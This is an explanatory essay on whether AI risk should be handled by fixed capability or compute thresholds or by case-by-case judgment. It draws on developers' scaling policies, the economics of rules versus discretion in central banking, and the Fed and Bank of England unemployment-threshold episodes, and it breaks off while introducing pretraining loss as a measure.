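# Fixed Thresholds or Case-by-Case Judgment in Responding to AI Risk Signals

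## What a threshold rule is and where AI policy uses one

A threshold rule is an advance commitment to take a specified action when a specified measurement crosses a set level. Central banks, public health agencies and dam operators have worked under such rules. The alternative is discretion, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge when the evidence arrives. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some governments that regulate them, have adopted threshold rules for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical computer systems or accelerate AI research beyond what people can follow.

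The reason to settle anything in advance is mostly timing. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A threshold rule is a possible way out because people can agree now on what evidence would be enough, and what to do then, even if they disagree about whether the danger is near. How well the rule works depends a great deal on its design.

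### The parts of a rule

A nursery school might try to stop infections from spreading by taking every child's temperature on arrival and sending any child at 38°C or above home for 24 hours. This rule has an indicator (body temperature), a level (38°C), a measuring schedule (on arrival) and a prescribed action (home for 24 hours). To apply it, the school also needs someone or something to determine whether a child has reached 38°C, and a policy on whether anyone may override the result. The school can fix each of these six parts or leave it open.

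| Part | Fixed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Temperature by ear thermometer | "Signs of illness" |
| Level | 38.0°C | "A high temperature" |
| Measuring schedule | Every child, on arrival and after lunch | Whenever a child looks unwell to the staff |
| Prescribed action | A parent collects the child within the hour; 24 hours at home | "Appropriate steps" |
| Decider | Whoever reads the thermometer | The head teacher, after talking to the parents |
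| Override | None | The head teacher may keep any child in |

If every part of the policy follows the middle column, applying it takes no human judgment. If every part follows the right-hand column, there is no rule, and the head teacher decides each case. Most real arrangements sit between these ends, and the number in the rule is a poor guide to where. A school can set its level to a tenth of a degree, but if the head teacher may ignore it at will, it is little more than advice. Each part can also take a position between the two columns. For example, the school might let the head teacher keep in a feverish child who had a vaccination the day before, provided she writes down the reason. This escape clause leaves her much less discretion than a general power to override the rule.

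### False alarms and missed alarms

A warm child may just have run from the car, and an infectious one may have no fever yet. So the nursery could send home a child who was no danger to anyone (a false alarm) or let in an infectious one (a missed alarm).

Suppose 100 children arrive one morning and ten are infectious. At 38°C, the rule might send home eight of the ten, along with nine healthy children. Lowering the threshold to 37.5°C might catch all ten but also send home 30 healthy children. Raising it to 39°C might send home only one healthy child but let six infectious children stay. These figures are invented, but wherever safe and dangerous cases produce overlapping readings, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, the school needs a better indicator, such as a swab test.

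The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let M be the harm from a missed alarm, F the harm from a false one, and p the probability, given the reading, that the danger is real. If acting removes the danger, then acting has the lower expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is the better choice when the probability of danger is above one per cent.

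For AI, a false alarm holds back a harmless model. Its developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. A missed alarm puts a dangerous model into use. Nobody has firm figures for the losses from either error. Two people can accept every test result and still want very different thresholds, because one thinks a missed alarm would do limited, temporary harm and the other thinks it could be a catastrophe.

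### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The nursery wants to prevent infections, and it checks temperature because that is what it can measure at the door. AI policy has a similar gap between the harm it aims to prevent and what it can measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates two kinds of threshold that people often confuse. A risk threshold states how much harm is too much, as a combination of likelihood and severity. A capability threshold states what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards.

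Older industries use risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries set two such thresholds and require operators to keep any risk between them as low as is reasonably practicable. A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

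Nobody can yet estimate those percentage points reliably. Testers can find out, with effort, whether a model gives competent advice on growing a pathogen, but testing the model cannot show how many people would misuse that advice or how well society would cope. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and use that map to work out the level of capability at which risk would pass the limit. The developer would then rely mainly on this capability threshold in day-to-day decisions. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is easier still to measure but less closely related to harm, so they would use it only as a first filter for closer scrutiny.

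A company that skips the first step and asks only whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm is, may set its threshold too strictly. It may also accept a different level of risk for cyberattacks than for biology without noticing. An explicit risk threshold makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates.

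Expert opinion roughly matches this argument. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, and that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. They also agreed that a company should disclose a breach. They did not agree on what else the company should do, even though the purpose of a threshold rule is to prescribe a response. The survey did not directly cover whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and some participants doubted that they are.

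### Where the if-then commitment came from

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define and argue for what they called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19 of that year. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and matched each level of capability to a set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

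Karnofsky put the idea in general terms in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Once a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y ready, and must hold back the model or stop work on it until they are. His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire is a model whose coaching could give someone with a college education but no special expertise a better than one-in-ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract that help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

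Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the "then" takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. This produces more false alarms but fewer missed ones. The size of the buffer turned out to be hard to set. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise number, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

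Karnofsky called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, which would release a developer if a rival that had made no commitment came close to building something more capable. He also thought the method was a bad fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He hoped that companies would try things out, standards bodies and auditors would refine them, and regulators would then write the workable parts into law. Some of this has happened. Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set their own thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

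### The rules in force in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that can help people with basic technical training, and the other covers models that can replace scarce world-class specialists. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research, for now AI research in particular. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally, which is a retreat from the 2023 promise.

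The research threshold shows how much judgment a numerical threshold can require. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains and that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year brings a gain of about 81-fold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and an oversight trust must also approve.

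Anthropic has now declared that threshold met. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company did so in a securities filing of November 10, "based on what we expect from future models", a day after judging that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet" for July.

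On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause looks like a use of discretion alongside the rule. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the research threshold with security projects, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment tests and outside review. The policy requires a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, but it allows the company to pause whenever it thinks fit.

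OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: High, which can amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which can open unprecedented ones. Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. This gap soon mattered, because OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was then preparing. Acting when a capability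 cannot be ruled out sets a much lower bar than waiting until it is confirmed, and makes false alarms more likely.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. The 2024 version defined these levels more firmly than the responses to them. As Karnofsky noted, it left the company to choose the safeguards for each level case by case. Google DeepMind revised the framework in 2025 and kept the levels.

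Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Koessler and colleagues, the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Larger developers of models above that threshold must publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Neither statute makes crossing the compute threshold a reason to stop.

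Firmer limits are so far only proposals. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders and teams backed by top-tier states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some limits set in law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles, including mandatory risk assessment, evaluators inside the companies and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their own successors. A speed limit requires a way to measure AI progress, and one proposal from November 2026 would use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training.

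## Why decision-makers bind themselves: the case from central banking

A legal speed limit on AI progress would take a choice away from people who may later want it badly. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether to restrict central banks in this way. Central banks set interest rates and so influence inflation and employment. The early advocates of rules mostly distrusted the people in charge. *The Veil of Discretion* (Clement, 2004) recounts that the Chicago economist Henry Simons complained in 1936 that businesses had to bet on what the monetary authorities would do next. Milton Friedman later argued that politicians would pressure a central bank before elections, and that even an honest bank would misjudge the size and timing of its moves. He wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed, published rate.

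An obvious reply to Simons and Friedman is that a wise and independent central banker can work out what the best rule would prescribe and do it, while keeping the freedom to act differently in an emergency. The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that this reply had weakened the case for rules until 1977, because discretion seemed to offer everything a rule did and more.

### Time inconsistency

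*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who chooses the best action at every moment can end up with a worse result than one who has to follow a rule. This is true even if the policymaker has good intentions, a goal that everyone shares and full knowledge of what each policy will do. It happens because people decide what to do today partly by guessing what the policymaker will do later.

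One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere, and the government would never have to decide whether to pay. But they can see that once the houses are up, protecting them will be the better choice, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense of both the houses and the levees.

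Patents pose the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public does best if anyone may copy it. But if governments always allowed copying, inventors would soon produce few new drugs, so governments grant patents and honour them even when they would rather not.

Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer the one its author wants to carry out when the time comes. In the flood-plain example, the government is right to build the levees once the houses are there, and nobody is being short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott explain that the problem arises because nothing makes the later government consider how people's expectations of its decision affected them earlier. They also showed that choosing the best action at each moment is the best policy overall if people's earlier decisions do not depend on what they expect the government to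 do, or if those decisions do not affect welfare. The article was one of two for which they received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

### A model of the temptation

Their main example was inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981) developed it into a model that economists still teach, in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*. The version here includes random shocks to the economy, so that discretion can be useful.

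Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour turns out cheap, firms hire more people and output goes up. The central bank dislikes inflation but would also like output to be higher than normal. Its loss in a given year is

Loss = p² + λ(y − k)²

where p is inflation, y is output above its normal level, k is the extra output the bank is tempted to seek, and λ is the weight it puts on output. Output depends on how far inflation exceeds what the public expected (pᵉ), and on a shock ε:

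y = a(p − pᵉ) + ε

The number a measures how strongly surprise inflation raises output. The shock has mean zero and variance σ². The bank sees the shock before choosing p, but the public has to set wages without knowing it.

Suppose a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and leave out the shocks for now. The bank promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, its loss is 8. If it breaks the promise and allows inflation of 1.33%, output rises by 1.33 points and the loss falls to 5.33. The bank therefore wants to cheat. The public can work this out, so it expects 1.33% the next time, but then the bank's best choice is 1.78%. This continues until expected and actual inflation both reach 2%, where the bank no longer gains from going higher. Output is then back to normal, and the loss is 12. If the bank suddenly delivered the zero inflation it once promised, it would cause a recession,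 because wages are set for 2%, and the loss would rise to 18.

The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Under discretion, the bank treats expected inflation as given and minimises its loss, which leads it to choose

p = λa(k + apᵉ − ε) / (1 + λa²)

The public expects the average of the inflation rates the bank would choose, and setting pᵉ equal to that average gives pᵉ = λak. This is the inflation bias, the amount by which average inflation exceeds zero because the bank cannot commit itself. The bias does not raise average output. Discretion does let the bank cushion shocks, however, so a shock of ε moves output by only ε/(1 + λa²) instead of ε.

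A rigid rule of zero inflation removes both the bias and the cushioning. The expected losses are:

- Discretion: λk²(1 + λa²) + λσ²/(1 + λa²)
- Zero-inflation rule: λ(k² + σ²)

The rule has the lower loss when k² is greater than σ²/(1 + λa²). With the numbers above, this holds when σ² is below 24, which means a typical shock is smaller than about 4.9 points of output.

A third possibility is a flexible rule, under which the bank commits to a formula that cushions shocks but keeps average inflation at zero.

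| Variance of shocks (σ²) | Loss under discretion | Loss under rigid rule | Loss under flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 24 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| 36 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 |

The flexible rule is best in every row, but enforcing it requires someone outside the bank who can check what the shock was. If only the bank knows, it can report a bad shock whenever it wants more output.

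### How much discretion to leave

In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) model a central bank that receives private information about the economy each period that helps determine the best level of inflation. Society wants the bank to use what it knows but also expects it to exaggerate. They looked for the constraints that best balance the value of the bank's information against the risk of exaggeration.

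The optimal rule is a fixed cap on inflation. Society sets the cap, and the bank may choose any inflation rate up to it. The cap does not depend on the bank's past conduct, so a bank that has recently claimed an emergency has the same freedom the next time. The rule sets no lower limit because the bank is always tempted to inflate too much, never too little. The stronger this temptation is relative to the value of the bank's private information, the lower the optimal cap. Beyond some point, the cap binds whatever the bank has learned, and the optimal amount of discretion is zero.

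The case for a simple cap depends on some assumptions. Athey and colleagues assume that the bank's information in one period is unrelated to its information in the next, and they need a technical condition on how that information is distributed. They give examples in which the condition fails and the best arrangement depends on the past. Kehoe's conclusion was harsher than the paper's moderate tone suggests. He told Clement that the case for leaving the central bank any discretion rests on its having information that others lack, and that he thought most economists would deny it does. Without such information, society can simply tell the bank what to do.

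### What carries over to AI

For AI, k represents the commercial or political pressure to go ahead with a model, and σ² represents variation in relevant facts that a rule cannot take into account. For example, a model might have passed a biology test because the questions were in its training data, or a model above the threshold might run only on a secure government network. The inequality favours a rule when the pressure is strong and these facts matter little. Because k is squared, if the pressure doubles, a rule is worth having with up to four times as much variance.

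Nobody has measured either quantity for AI, so the inequality can only help identify what people disagree about. Someone should want a rule if they think that companies will talk themselves into releasing almost anything and that tests capture most of what matters, but not if they think the tests are poor and the decision-makers are careful.

Private information is probably more important in AI than in monetary policy. Many people outside a central bank study the same economic statistics as its staff, but a developer may be the only one to have used its newest model. By Kehoe's reasoning, this is an argument for discretion, but outsiders can weaken that argument by learning more of what the developer knows. METR checked the shock, as the flexible rule requires, when it used Anthropic's private figures to calculate how much AI research had sped up.

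The economic model does not show that an AI developer would be better off binding itself. In the model, a central bank that gives in to temptation gains nothing on average because everyone expected it to, whereas a developer that releases a risky AI system earns revenue even if the release was expected. The public might be better off if developers were bound, but that is an argument for regulation more than for a voluntary promise.

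A promise benefits the developer itself only if it changes how others behave, which is the condition Kydland and Prescott identified. A rival might slow down if it trusted the developer to do so, or a government might hold off on stricter laws. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example may be a better guide here than their inflation example. Suppose hospitals and banks plan their services around a model due next year, assuming the company will release it whatever the tests show. By the time the results arrive, holding the model back would do a lot of damage, so the company has more reason to release it than it had at the start. If customers had believed the company would keep to a threshold, some of them would have made other plans.

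The analogy also fails because a central bank sets interest rates many times a year, which gives it a reputation to lose. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found that repeated dealings can partly replace a formal rule. In their model, a bank that fears for its credibility produces results between those of discretion and those of the ideal rule, and they are closer to discretion when the bank cares less about the future. A developer may cross a particular capability threshold only once, and if it believes that the next two years will decide the whole contest, concern for its reputation in year five will not restrain it much. This strengthens the case for a formal commitment, but it also means that nobody can test the rule repeatedly and correct it.

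AI developers also face competition, whereas a central bank has no rival issuing its currency. In the model, the bank's restraint does not lower average output. A developer that stops alone may lose customers to a company that continues, and the public may still face much the same danger. Some AI commitments include escape clauses for this reason. A law binding every developer would remove much of this competitive pressure, at least where it applies.

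The loss formula adds up good and bad years as if one could make up for the other, which is reasonable for a point of inflation but not for an irreversible catastrophe. Even the most rigid rule could fail to prevent a catastrophe, because it might not cover a danger that nobody thought to test for, and a developer that followed it to the letter would release the model anyway. The one-sided cap that Athey and colleagues derived seems a better pattern. The developer could never proceed above the threshold but could always stop below it. Anthropic's policy has the second of these features, since it lets the company pause whenever it thinks fit.

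### Taylor's rule and the historical record

The theory says that a rule can do better than good judgment, and economists have tried to find out whether it does. Their usual yardstick is a formula that the Stanford economist John Taylor published in 1993:

interest rate = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here p is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 2% and output at normal, the formula gives an interest rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, it gives 7%, so the rate rises by more than inflation and borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms. Taylor showed that the formula closely matched what the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) did from 1987 to 1992, although the Fed was not following it. He saw it as a guide that policymakers could consult alongside other information, and did not want any central bank to apply it mechanically.

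Later researchers used the formula to identify when the Fed stayed near the rule and when it strayed. In a 2014 article, *Deviations from Rules-Based Policy and Their Effects*, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan did this for the years from the mid-1960s onwards and found that inflation and unemployment were closer to desirable levels when the Fed stayed near the rule. Taylor reached a similar conclusion when he compared the two decades after 1985 with the years that followed.

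These comparisons suggest that rule-like policy helps keep an economy stable, but they don't prove it. A central bank can easily stay near a formula when little is going wrong, so stability may instead produce rule-like policy. The early 1980s count as a departure from the formula because the Fed kept interest rates well above it, yet most economists credit that departure with ending the high inflation of the 1970s. The results also depend on the version of the formula used. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, argued that its policy in the early 2000s looked much less lax if the formula used forecast inflation instead of past inflation. And because statisticians revise their estimates of output for years, a policymaker applying the formula at the time may get a different interest rate from a historian applying it later.

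Some practitioners object to rules more directly. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, told a conference of economists in January 2004 that simple rules would be inadequate "at crucial points". According to Clement, Janet Yellen, a former Fed governor, agreed that the Fed's most important contributions under Greenspan had probably come when it departed from the rule in response to unusual risks. Those successes were recent, and the financial crisis of 2008 was still four years away. Taylor and others blamed part of that crisis on interest rates that had been too low for too long. But Mervyn King, who ran the Bank of England, said at the same 2004 conference that explicit inflation targets had worked well as a constraint on him.

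During the crisis, the formula also gave interest rates too low for a central bank to set. With inflation at 1% and output 7% below normal, it gives a rate of −1%. The Fed had already cut its rate almost to zero and had little room to go lower, but it could still make promises about the future.

### Two unemployment thresholds

Long-term interest rates depend on where investors expect short-term rates to go. If a central bank can persuade them that it will keep short-term rates low for years, long-term rates fall at once, and people and firms borrow more. But once the economy recovers, the bank may prefer to raise rates earlier than it promised, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Publishing a threshold was one way to make the promise clearer and harder for the bank to ignore later.

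By October 2012, the Federal Reserve expected to keep interest rates near zero until at least mid-2015. On December 12, it replaced that date with economic conditions (Federal Reserve, 2012). It expected near-zero rates to remain appropriate at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, the Fed projected inflation one to two years ahead at no more than 2.5%, and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. It also said it would consider other information about jobs, prices and financial markets.

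Unemployment was then 7.7%. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) record why most of the committee that sets US interest rates preferred a number to a date. With a number, the public could work out for itself that the interest rate rise would come earlier if the economy did better than expected, and later if it did worse. A few members would have preferred a description in words, because they worried that people would take 6.5% for the Fed's long-run goal or for a trigger for an immediate rise. The committee agreed to make clear that it would not follow the thresholds mechanically. Some members had also noticed that part of November's fall in unemployment came from people leaving the labour force, which lowers the unemployment rate without anyone finding a job.

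Most of the forecasts that the Federal Reserve (2012) issued at the same meeting put unemployment between 6.8% and 7.3% at the end of 2014, and between 6.0% and 6.6% a year later. These forecasts were consistent with the old date of 2015. But unemployment had already fallen to 6.7% when the committee met in March 2014. Inflation was lower than the Fed had expected, so the Fed did not want to raise rates.

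The Fed dealt with this in two steps. In December 2013 it said it would probably hold the rate near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. On March 19, 2014, the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped the 6.5% threshold and said it would assess progress towards full employment and 2% inflation using a wide range of information. It said its policy intentions had not changed.

At her first press conference as Fed chair, Yellen defended both the threshold and its removal. She said the threshold had helped markets understand the Fed (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). It had been easy to set because nobody on the committee thought an economy with unemployment above 6.5% was close to full employment. But as the rate approached that level, people wanted to know what would happen next, which the threshold did not specify. The committee had never believed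 that unemployment alone could describe the labour market. One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new statement because he thought it weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to get inflation back up to 2%.

The Bank of England's threshold lasted an even shorter time. In August 2013 its Monetary Policy Committee said it would not raise Bank Rate, its main interest rate, above 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) explains the committee's reasoning. The committee chose unemployment because the figures were fairly steady, were seldom revised much, and were understood by the public. It also wanted to avoid relying on the far more uncertain estimates of the "output gap", the difference between actual output and what the economy could sustain. It chose a level between the unemployment rate at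 the time, 7.8%, and its staff's estimate of the medium-term equilibrium rate, around 6.5%.

The committee called 7% a threshold and not a trigger, meaning that reaching it would lead only to a reassessment. It also attached three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the guidance:

- The committee judged that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher.
- The public's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer stable enough.
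- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates posed a serious threat to financial stability that regulators could not otherwise contain.

All these conditions may have weakened the message. Market interest rates in Britain rose after the announcement, although the guidance was meant to keep them from rising too soon. In its September minutes, the Bank of England (2013) cited good economic news and developments in the US as causes. It also thought investors might have expected a lower threshold or less strict knockouts.

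The forecast turned out to be the bigger problem. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), the committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after its forecast period ended in the third quarter of 2016 as before then. In November, according to The Independent's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast for UK economy*, the Bank now thought unemployment was more likely than not to reach 7% by the third quarter of 2015. The economist Costas Milas argued in *The Bank of England's inflation report* that it might take until the second quarter of 2016.

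Yet unemployment fell most of the way to the threshold in half a year, averaging 7.1% over the three months to November 2013. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) explains that the committee had expected firms to get more out of their existing workers as demand recovered. Instead, productivity barely improved and firms met the demand by hiring, so almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement. At the same time, the staff lowered their estimate of equilibrium unemployment to between 6% and 6.5%, which changed the basis for setting the threshold where it was.

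In February 2014, before unemployment had reached 7%, the Bank issued new guidance. It would aim to use up the economy's spare capacity, which it put at 1% to 1.5% of GDP, over two to three years, and any rate rises would be gradual. This replaced a number anyone could look up with one the Bank had to estimate. Six months earlier, it had avoided such measures because they were too uncertain. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) still gave the same range for spare capacity. In *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* (Johnstone, 2014), analysts said the policy had become confusing. The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, denied that it had failed. As The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules* reported, he pointed out that investors still expected low interest rates even though the economy had recovered.

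Carney had a point, because both banks kept their promise not to raise rates before unemployment fell to a certain level. The Fed waited until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%, and the Bank of England until November 2017, when it was a little over 4%. The thresholds worked as a guarantee against raising rates too early, but they were almost no use for predicting when the banks would raise them.

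Under most AI commitments, a developer that passes a capability threshold is supposed to have safeguards ready or hold the model back, whereas a central bank that passed its threshold only had to reassess the economy. The Bank of England reached its threshold more than two years earlier than it had forecast, even though the threshold was based on one of the best-measured quantities in economics. A developer that reaches its threshold that early may have to choose between stopping work and rewriting the threshold.

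## Choosing what to measure: compute, pretraining loss and capability tests

AI danger has no agreed, regularly published measure like the unemployment rate, so people who write thresholds have to choose a substitute. The main candidates are the amount of computing used to train a model, how well the model predicts text after the first stage of training, and the finished model's test scores. A developer can know the amount of computing before training begins, but can know the test scores only once the model exists. However, the amount of computing is the poorest guide to danger of the three.

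### Training compute

Training an ordinary language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The developer can calculate this total while still planning the run, and an inspector can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran, without either of them having to decide what counts as dangerous.

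The weakness of compute as a measure is that the same number of operations produces more capability every year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute and that many of the recent gains came from better algorithms.

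The count covers all of a model's training, including the later stages, as the forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. California's threshold may therefore still cover the strongest Claude models, but it misses others that were at the frontier when they came out.

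How quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that their efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train now will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months, which is how long SB 53 has been law.

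Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress. They trained small models on different combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better model design 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than doubled each year. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years before developers could match today's model at a compute threshold using a tenth of the compute.

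The slower figure probably understates progress at the frontier. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and they studied only the first stage of training. Many innovations help little at that size but much more at larger ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his hypothetical example, one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. A legislature could set a threshold that falls automatically each year, but it would have to choose a rate, and the available estimates differ widely.

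It could also lower the threshold once. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. Each further cut would cover more small developers and more inefficient models that can do little harm.

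Falling compute needs are also a problem for treaties. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. These agreements assume that training a dangerous model requires a cluster large enough to be monitored, which becomes less likely as compute needs fall.

One alternative is to limit the total compute a company uses to make AI more capable, whatever the size of any single model. This would also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work would count toward the limit. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would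 count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety. Under the narrower definition, somebody has to classify each project, which brings back some of the judgment that counting operations avoided.

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error in the first stage, so a developer knows it before the model has learned most of the skills that testers look for.

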